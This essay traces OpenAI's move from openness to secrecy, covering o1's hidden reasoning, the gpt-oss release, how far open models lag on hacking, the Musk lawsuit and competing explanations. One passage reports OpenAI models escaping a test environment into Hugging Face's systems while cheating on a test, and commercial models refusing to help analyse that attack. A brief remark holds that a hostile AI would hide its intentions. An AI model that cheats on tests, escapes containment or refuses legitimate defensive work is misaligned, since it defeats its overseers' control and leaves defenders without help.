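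This is a reasonable argument for hiding the text from the general public, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't show it to vetted researchers, who might notice signs of manipulation that its staff had missed. Competitive advantage explains more of the decision. Shevlane had described how to copy a model by training another on its answers, and a rival would probably learn more from o1's full reasoning than from its answers alone. OpenAI did not spell this out, but it acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

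GPT-3's customers had never received the model's weights, but they could read the text it produced. With o1, OpenAI also withheld the text of the model's reasoning. Developers still had to pay for that text, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found frustrating. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview, an early version of o1, from its API, according to a later version of its announcement. Researchers who tested o1-preview through the API in 2024 can no longer repeat their tests there.

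## Open weights again, and closed frontier models, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

While answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't its highest priority. He also called R1 a very good model and said he expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in previous years.

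Fortune described the question as being about publishing research, while Willison (2025) described it as being about releasing weights. OpenAI has since done more to release weights than to publish research. In 2023 Sutskever had called open-sourcing "a great thing" for weak models and irresponsible beyond some level of ability. Altman could have agreed and still thought the models of early 2025 were weak enough to share, but he didn't mention danger in the passages the two accounts quoted.

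### What OpenAI gave away with gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model roughly matched o4-mini, a hosted reasoning model, on the main reasoning tests. It has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each word or part of a word, so it can run on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. The licence lets people modify the models and sell what they make with them.

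OpenAI also published the number of layers and how the models divide work among their parts, which it had refused to do for GPT-4, and it released code for running them. It disclosed much less about how it had trained them. It described the data as mostly English text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, far less detail than in the GPT-3 paper. It listed the main stages of training but did not give enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The headline of *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the company as "still keeping its most valuable IP under wraps".

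Anyone running gpt-oss can read its whole chain of thought. As with o1, OpenAI had not trained the reasoning to look acceptable, and it warned developers not to show the text to their users because it might be harmful or false. It hoped that researchers would use the text to build their own ways of monitoring models. In 2024 OpenAI had given much the same facts about o1 as a reason to hide the reasoning, but now it treated a warning as enough. The competitive argument for hiding the reasoning was also weaker for gpt-oss, because OpenAI had better models that it kept closed.

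One of them, GPT-5, came out as a hosted model two days later. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is 150.0 for GPT-5, 146.9 for o4-mini and 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b looks somewhat weaker there than in OpenAI's comparison, although the margin of error on its score is wide enough to include a tie.

### Judging the worst case

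People who download a model can remove its refusals, so OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The altered versions still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the High level in the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, where a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

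OpenAI's researchers also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. They concluded that it might add slightly to what those models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI wrote that it had adopted many of their recommendations.

The comparison with other open models is the weaker of the two tests. It becomes easier to pass each time another developer releases an open model, so a series of developers could each add a little risk and together add a great deal. OpenAI had used similar reasoning for the last step of GPT-2's release. The High threshold doesn't have this weakness, because it stays the same whatever other companies release. But the result of that test is only as reliable as the attempt to make the model dangerous, and someone may later find a better way to do that, when OpenAI can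 no longer withdraw the model.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement of its aims signed by its chief executive (Altman, 2026). Altman wrote that a small handful of companies might hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people might hold it in a decentralised way. He much preferred the second, as OpenAI's founders had in 2015. But his principles differ from the 2018 Charter on sharing.

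| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Most of it published then, less expected later | No mention |
| Spreading AI | AGI used for everyone's benefit | "Truly general AI" for as many people as possible |
| Other developers | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Expect periods of working with others to solve safety problems before going further |
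| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No equivalent statement |
| Holding back | Safety and security will reduce publishing | OpenAI may trade some of people's power to use AI for more protection |

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing less, as forecast in its Charter, and the new principles contain no statement to replace that forecast. Altman wrote about products and services, and about giving users as much freedom as the company reasonably can. This is close to Sutskever's view in 2016 that OpenAI should share the fruits of AI but did not have to share the science. Euronews (2026) described the change as a shift from the Charter's language of duty to a promise to democratise AI at every level.

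If people can use a superintelligence only on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI keeps most of the power that Altman worried about. He partly answered this objection by writing that key decisions about AI need democratic processes and should not be left to laboratories, but he didn't propose a particular process.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it wasn't sure how they would affect society, and that this worry was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. In March 2025 the company had instead attributed its caution to a belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Altman's explanation is closer to what OpenAI wrote in 2019. He credited the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems in steps so that society can adjust.

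### The open-weights letter

By July 2026 some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. When reporters asked Brockman about a ban on 23 July, he avoided opposing it outright but repeated that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026).

The next day a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. More than 270 organisations had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

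The signatories argued that open weights let hospitals, factories and universities build on advanced models without training their own. They said customers could keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and competition would spread the gains instead of leaving them "concentrated in a few hands". They accepted that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also warned that relying on a few closed models was risky, because these can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

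Much of this resembles Altman's answer about Dr. Evil, but he was talking about AI that would surpass human intelligence. The 2026 signatories did not mention AGI or superintelligence. They recommended cheap, specialised models for most jobs and the strongest models only for the hardest problems.

They also compared open weights with open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Maintainers repair flaws in public code, and honest users install the repairs. But someone who wants to misuse a model can keep using the old copy for years after a safer version is released.

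Signing the letter committed OpenAI to very little. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more compute, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions, but none of them promised to release a model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the letter was clearly meant to discourage the government from banning or limiting open weights in the name of safety. Axios pointed out that how a company makes money tends to predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to go public. By that reasoning OpenAI should not have signed, so its signature is mild evidence that money wasn't the whole explanation. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid joining Anthropic in opposing the rest of the industry.

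### Running a model and building one

In August 2026, Alexander took back part of his 2015 objection in a note at the end of *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he and other critics had not yet known about compute, training and scaling, and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak. If that had been true, he wrote, anyone with an open-weight model could have been "their own frontier lab", whereas people today can use such a model but can't improve upon it.

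Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train gpt-oss-120b and 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about thirteen times as many, to train GPT-5. It is confident of the first figure but labels the second speculative. A single chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second would need about 155 years to repeat the training of gpt-oss-120b and about 2,100 years to repeat that of GPT-5. Running the finished gpt-oss-120b takes only one good chip.

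Someone who downloads weights therefore gets a copy of what a laboratory could do at one moment, without the means to make the next advance. In the invented example of the monopolist and the accident, the recipients' shortage of compute was enough to make sharing slightly worthwhile, even with a high ceiling.

The same shortage limits how much openness can weaken a monopoly. A university with gpt-oss doesn't depend on OpenAI for everyday work, and nobody can switch off its copy, but it has no way to catch up with the company that built GPT-5.

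Alexander was also a little too absolute in writing that people can't improve an open model. They can't easily make it better at everything, but they can train it further at one thing, as Wallace and colleagues did on purpose, and misuse usually requires only one ability. His explanation of the old mistake is slightly generous to himself, since he had already given Dr. Amoral a supercomputer in 2015. He hadn't realized how few people would be able to afford one.

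### How far behind open models are

The strongest downloadable models have trailed the strongest closed ones by months rather than years. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, from January to May 2026. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 158.2.

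The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed only some technical background, and the hardest would normally need someone with ten or more years of experience. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

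AISI also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considered this weaker evidence, because it had only a few such networks and a model might stall from poor planning as well as poor hacking. The networks also had no defenders.

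| Who measured it | Ability | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Working out furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
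| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI figures suggest that open models were catching up at hacking between 2025 and the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's October figure for GLM-5.3, a newer model, is a longer lag, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. AISI and the US government's testing centre later found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, also trailed the leading US closed models at hacking.

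AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. They were also cheaper. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

### Alexander's reasons for waiting

Alexander said in his August essay that he was neutral about open weights. He wrote that they were the only way an AI could truly belong to its user, and that they might determine whether people in an AI economy resembled free farmers or "corporate serfs". He also wrote that they removed every means of stopping criminals from using AI. He doubted that open weights could last but saw no need to campaign against them.

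On losing control of AI, he noted that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what its makers intend, so hobbyists can't undo safety that the big companies haven't achieved. If the companies did achieve it, he expected them to be about six months ahead of the best open model, as they had been for several years. Their obedient AIs could use that time to warn people and prepare a defence.

The measured lead is between four and seven months, so Alexander's figure was about right. That may not be long enough. Bostrom's hypothetical developer needed six months to build and test a way of controlling a finished system, which would use up Alexander's whole margin. The plan also requires the closed AIs to be trustworthy, and he says they aren't yet.

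He found human misuse more troubling, and his answer rested on a theory of politics. He argued that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one has happened, so it is worth spending political effort in advance only when the first small disaster would come too late. He thought this was true of superintelligence, because a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it could win outright. He expected criminal hacking, by contrast, to cause some billions of dollars of damage, after which everyone would panic and ban open weights.

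Bioterrorism scared him more, but he noted that the typical bioterrorist attack listed on Wikipedia had killed nobody. He expected AI to make such attacks twice as effective long before it made them a thousand times as effective, and thought governments would act as soon as people died. The best objection, which he raised himself, was that bioterrorists are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attacks while they were still weak enough to serve as a warning. He thought it more likely that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would get the public's attention in any case.

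A ban after the first disaster would stop new releases, but the model that caused the disaster would remain on thousands of computers, which is another difficulty he didn't discuss. His plan works if the ban comes before the next model, the really dangerous one. With several Chinese companies releasing models every few months, governments would have to move quickly and agree with each other.

Part of his case was tactical. Supporters of open weights were numerous and confident, and safety campaigners who fought them would lose influence they needed to address the threat of superintelligence. But he also thought the supporters had a point and deserved a chance to show that they could manage the dangers. "If this ends up destroying the world, sorry, I meant well," he wrote.

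### The case against wide release

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website in late July that it had never asked for one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

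He agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He questioned their claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that giving everyone the same abilities helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone cause a pandemic quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. The same imbalance weakened Altman's answer about Dr. Evil. Amodei wanted laboratories to be required to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

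His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would have stronger AI than the United States. He wrote that this danger didn't depend on whether the model was open, and that the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret for its army. So the letter's chief critic also worried about a monopoly. His remedy was to keep powerful chips away from such governments, which relies on the same shortage of compute that makes open weights less dangerous.

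Tests have begun to produce evidence that open-weight models can be misused. Firefox's developers make security fixes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and its makers can't cut off someone who uses it for attacks. However, attacking a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, and Firefox's developers could reduce the danger by sending out updates sooner.

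Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. These were closed models run by their developer, so secrecy had not prevented a loss of control. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. This supports the signatories' claim that defenders need models of their own, but it also supports Amodei's concern, because a model that will analyse an attack without refusing may also help to carry one out.

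### What OpenAI still keeps

OpenAI's behaviour since 2025 fits Sutskever's distinction between weak and strong models fairly well. It released the weights of gpt-oss after deciding that the model was below the High threshold and weaker than the models it sold. It kept the weights of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber private. Both can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical for hacking, the level above High. Under the standard it used for gpt-oss, OpenAI couldn't have released either model's weights.

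The same decisions fit the commercial explanation equally well, since the models that OpenAI considers too dangerous to give away are also the ones that people will pay most for. The safety explanation would fit better if OpenAI released a weak model that was selling well, or withheld a dangerous one that nobody wanted to buy. The release of the gpt-oss models came closest to such a case, because customers could use them instead of o4-mini and pay OpenAI nothing. But DeepSeek and others were already giving away models of similar strength, so OpenAI would probably have lost some of those customers anyway.

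Restricting a model also only delays public access to its abilities. AISI described the lag before open models catch up as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. If the lag is still the 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI measured in October 2026, people will be able to download a model with Astra's hacking ability by about April 2027, whatever OpenAI decides to release.

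## Did beliefs about AI's limits cause the change?

Altman promised in a December 2015 interview with Levy that everyone would get OpenAI's technology, and in the same interview he said he expected AI to surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's leaders held that belief while they were promising to share, so it can't explain by itself why they stopped. There are four main possible explanations. The leaders may have come to think that powerful AI was close, and too dangerous to give away. Compute became very expensive. OpenAI gained rivals it wanted to stay ahead of and products it wanted to sell. Or it may no longer have needed openness to attract staff.

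| Explanation | When OpenAI would close | What it would close |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI looks near | When its forecasts shorten, whatever its finances | The most dangerous work, while weak models stay open |
| Compute costs too much | When it starts to need outside capital | Whatever customers will pay for |
| Competition and profit | When rivals could use its work to catch up | Anything that gives it a lead, dangerous or not |
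| Openness is no longer needed for hiring | When it can attract people with pay and fame | The papers and code that researchers like to publish |

These explanations overlap. Expensive compute creates a need for profit, and believing that AGI is near is a reason to buy it. The most useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ, such as a model that OpenAI thought fairly harmless but kept to itself. Some of that evidence became public because Musk sued.

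### What "open" meant in court

In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves and breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donations for the purpose the donors intended. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's non-profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

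Musk testified that he had favoured the name OpenAI because "the 'open' in OpenAI represents open source", according to TechYes' *Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own* (2026), a copy of The Verge's live coverage. He also said he had given the laboratory his money and time because of its non-profit, open-source mission, according to *Live updates*, daily courtroom notes from the local television station KTVU. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, reminded him of the "Yup" he had sent Sutskever in 2016, then asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to AIChief's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*, another repost of The Verge.

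Musk dated the betrayal to 2023, when Microsoft announced a large new investment, and said Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not broken the promise. He therefore didn't treat the closing of GPT-3 in 2020 as the decisive breach. An earlier date would have hurt his case, because he had only two to three years to sue.

KTVU reported that when Brockman was asked in testimony whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, he replied "No". That is hard to accept, because OpenAI had published the code for Gym in 2016, and in July 2017 Sutskever told him and Musk that DeepMind was using one of OpenAI's published algorithms. Perhaps Brockman meant only OpenAI's most advanced systems. He also testified that he had disliked Musk's plan to move the work to Tesla, partly because Musk intended to pursue AGI there in secret. By his account, Musk, who later sued over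 openness, favored more secrecy than Brockman did in early 2018.

In their closing argument, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had publicly amended its certificate of incorporation in 2022 to remove the aim of open-sourcing technology. According to KTVU's notes, OpenAI did this because it didn't want to accelerate competitors' progress. The notes are a loose paraphrase, and it isn't clear whether the lawyers or Altman gave this explanation. The explanation is also ambiguous, because OpenAI could have been worried that competitors would take its customers or that they would build something dangerous.

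The court had little opportunity to find out whether beliefs about AI caused the change. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said. The witnesses also had a lot at stake. Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyer suggested that Brockman's share of OpenAI could be worth more than $30 billion if the company went public. The witnesses' messages from years earlier are better evidence of their motives than their testimony.

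On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found a claim too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. The judge hadn't decided that either. Before the trial, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust had existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

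Musk said he would appeal, but other claims in the case were still open, so he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May. When Mondaq wrote about the case, some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted his request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

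The remaining claims in Oakland concern competition, including whether OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing rivals. A separate case in Texas, over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, is due for trial on 15 March 2027. Neither case will settle what the founders promised to share.

### The promise that left the tax filings

American charities describe their mission in a yearly tax return, which the tax authority can use to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. In the returns for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and promised, as in its California registration, to share its plans and capabilities openly. It dropped both statements from its 2018 return.

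The date of the change is weak evidence of its cause. A tax return covers a year that has already ended, so OpenAI can't have completed the 2018 one before 2019, the year in which it withheld GPT-2 and set up its for-profit company. The change could reflect fear of misuse or the arrival of investors. OpenAI was also slow to update the text. Its 2023 return still described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", four years after it had begun taking investors' money.

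Later edits to OpenAI's mission statement changed its stated role. Until the 2020 tax return, it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", which it could do by publishing. From 2021, its goal was to develop and deploy safe AI itself. It added "safely" to the mission in 2022, and in the 2024 return it cut the statement to one sentence, giving its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

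Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the 2024 cut, argued in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had changed its words and approach "to serve the same goal" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Ebrahim's evidence concerns safety and money, and OpenAI had dropped its promise of openness long before the 2024 cut. OpenAI still discloses a good deal about its models' capabilities, so it has partly kept that promise.

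### How far belief explains the dates

Some of OpenAI's staff were frightened of AI in private as well as in public. In his January 2018 email defending OpenAI's record, Brockman told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race. Musk was a donor who shared that fear, so Brockman had a reason to say it. But some of Brockman's colleagues felt strongly enough to challenge Musk.

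Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk announced his departure to the staff in February 2018 and seemed to want to build AGI very fast. Achiam told him this was reckless. He testified that nobody knew at the time whether a program left running overnight might be able to take over the world by morning, or whether that was science fiction. Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a jackass. Achiam may be biased, since he has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but the trophy suggests that others shared his worry.

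The belief that powerful AI was near fits OpenAI's conduct in 2018 and early 2019 well. Its leaders had come to expect it sooner, and OpenAI then warned in its Charter that it would publish less and held back GPT-2 before it had any investors to please. The belief also fits the release of the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, since by then OpenAI had found little sign of misuse.

Fear of a race to AGI explains OpenAI's decisions much less well from 2020 onward. A laboratory that mainly feared such a race should have been most reluctant to publish the GPT-3 paper, because it gave rivals detailed evidence that making a language model much larger also made it much more capable. OpenAI published the paper but withheld the model's weights.

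An email Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, made public through the lawsuit, is even harder to explain by fear. In the part that Willison (2026) reproduces, Altman said he wanted to build and release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and to do it soon, before the British company Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing equally powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

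Altman was proposing to give away a model of that strength, so he evidently didn't think it was too dangerous to release. Yet OpenAI released no such model until gpt-oss, almost three years later, and never released GPT-3 itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, fewer competitors can make everyone safer, so Altman could have had a safety reason for wanting fewer rivals. But he didn't give one in the passage that Willison quotes.

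### Compute and the investors

OpenAI began permanently withholding its models' weights soon after its funding changed, but years after its leaders' beliefs had changed. Sutskever had accepted the case for secrecy in January 2016, but OpenAI withheld nothing important for the next three years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and eleven months later OpenAI launched its first product without releasing the model's weights.

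Brockman testified that in 2017 he and the other founders realised that compute was the resource they most needed. Altman later made the same point in a text message to Musk, writing that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that a deal with Microsoft was the way to get them with the least compromise. He added that OpenAI would still decide how to release its work and would keep offering everyone access to its best language model through the API. TechYes' *A Musk Altman Twitter spat* (2026) quotes the message. Musk was publicly complaining that OpenAI had changed, so Altman had good reason to present the deal as a necessity, but the message matches what OpenAI's leaders had told each other since 2017.

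The investors also wanted access that the public didn't have. On 25 March 2018, two weeks before OpenAI published its Charter, Zilis told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. She thought they were willing to invest "just for access reasons". That access would be worth little if OpenAI were about to publish the same research. The Charter predicted that OpenAI would publish less, but it did not mention companies that might pay to see the work early.

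OpenAI needed compute because of what its leaders believed about AI. A lab that expected progress to stall near its 2017 level would not have needed billions of dollars, and Sutskever wanted more GPUs because he thought enough of them would lead to AGI. Beliefs about how far AI could go therefore helped cause the secrecy, but mostly in a different way from the one Alexander described. They persuaded OpenAI's leaders to raise a great deal of money, and the money gave them something to protect. If the leaders had thought AI could go just as far, but that a few clever ideas would get it there cheaply, as Sutskever did in early 2016, they could have afforded to keep giving away their models.

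Money doesn't explain everything OpenAI stopped sharing. A company that sells hosted access to a model has to keep the model's weights private, but it can still describe how it built the model. OpenAI described how it built GPT-3 but refused to do so for GPT-4, when it had much more money.

### Competition

Competition explains OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 better than beliefs about AI's limits do, and it was the main reason Sutskever gave at the time. It also explains why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but not that of the weaker gpt-oss.

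People inside OpenAI had noticed the pressure before the company had a product. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including past and current employees. She reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2020 that fierce competitiveness and the need for ever more funding had eroded the company's ideals of transparency and openness. Most of her sources were anonymous, and some were former employees who may have left unhappily. But her article appeared four months before OpenAI began selling GPT-3, so she can't have inferred the commercial motive from the product.

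Personal gain is a cruder version of the same explanation. Musk's lawyers read to the jury from Brockman's August 2017 journal, in which he considered a plan to get away from Musk and noted that it would take him to $1 billion. This is good evidence that Brockman thought about money while the founders were discussing a for-profit company. It does little to explain the secrecy, because he could have become just as rich from a company that published its methods, provided customers still paid to use its models.

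OpenAI's emphasis seems to have depended on whom it was addressing. If its leaders had used danger as a cover for commerce, they would have talked about danger in public and money in private. They roughly did so in 2018, when the Charter emphasized safety while Karpathy was telling Musk that open research helped Google and Altman was courting investors. But in early 2016, Sutskever worried in private about an unsafe AI while Altman and Musk praised openness to journalists. By 2023 Sutskever was telling a reporter that competition mattered more than safety, which is hard to reconcile with a cover story. A year later, in its reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI returned to Sutskever's 2016 remark about getting closer to AI and left out competitors.

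Competition alone doesn't explain why OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Karpathy had already warned about helping Google, and a laboratory guided only by competition would have kept its methods secret.

### What recruiting can explain

The missing reason may be that researchers wanted to publish their work, which Sutskever had in mind in 2016. That would explain why papers were the last thing OpenAI gave up. It kept describing how it built its best models until 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made it famous.

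By January 2018 Brockman believed that OpenAI lost candidates "pretty much only" on pay. A for-profit company could offer shares, which a charity could not, so after 2019 OpenAI had a better way to recruit those people than offering the freedom to publish.

This helps explain why OpenAI lost little by becoming secretive, but not why it wanted to. A company that doesn't need papers to recruit might still publish them out of habit or goodwill. It needs another motive to withhold them, and Sutskever gave one in 2023.

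### Laboratories with other beliefs and other businesses

If fear of powerful AI were the main cause of secrecy, the laboratories most afraid of it should have become secretive first. Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned Musk in January 2016 that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, yet his staff and Google's other researchers kept publishing papers. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, on which GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 all depend. Karpathy had feared that OpenAI's openness would help Google for free, but the most valuable help went from Google to OpenAI.

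DeepMind tightened its rules much later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. Hassabis had believed for at least nine years that openness could be dangerous, but OpenAI had become a serious threat to Google's business more recently, after it built ChatGPT.

Meta earns its money from advertising, and it began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that this didn't undercut Meta's income, since Meta's business, unlike that of its closed competitors, wasn't selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary in April 2026, but released Muse Glimmer with open weights within the same year. Reporters attributed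 this return to open weights to Chinese competition. Zuckerberg is unlikely to have become much less worried about superintelligence in a few months, so a change in his beliefs probably doesn't explain the return, though he may have thought these particular models too weak to matter.

Secrecy at xAI, the for-profit company Musk founded in 2023, is the hardest case to explain by belief alone. He had feared concentration of power in AI for more than a decade, and he told a jury that openness was the point of OpenAI. When he testified, xAI was still keeping its most advanced models closed.

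Laboratories that are behind, such as DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, have more to gain from sharing. A free model can win them users and push down the leader's prices. Altman hoped an open GPT-3 would have a similar effect on Stability AI in 2022. The leaders have the most to lose from sharing, but they also have the most dangerous models, so in most of these cases we can't tell whether greed or caution led to secrecy. Clearer evidence of caution would be a leading laboratory that kept its models secret even though it didn't sell them. OpenAI came closest when it withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, but it released the full model nine months later.
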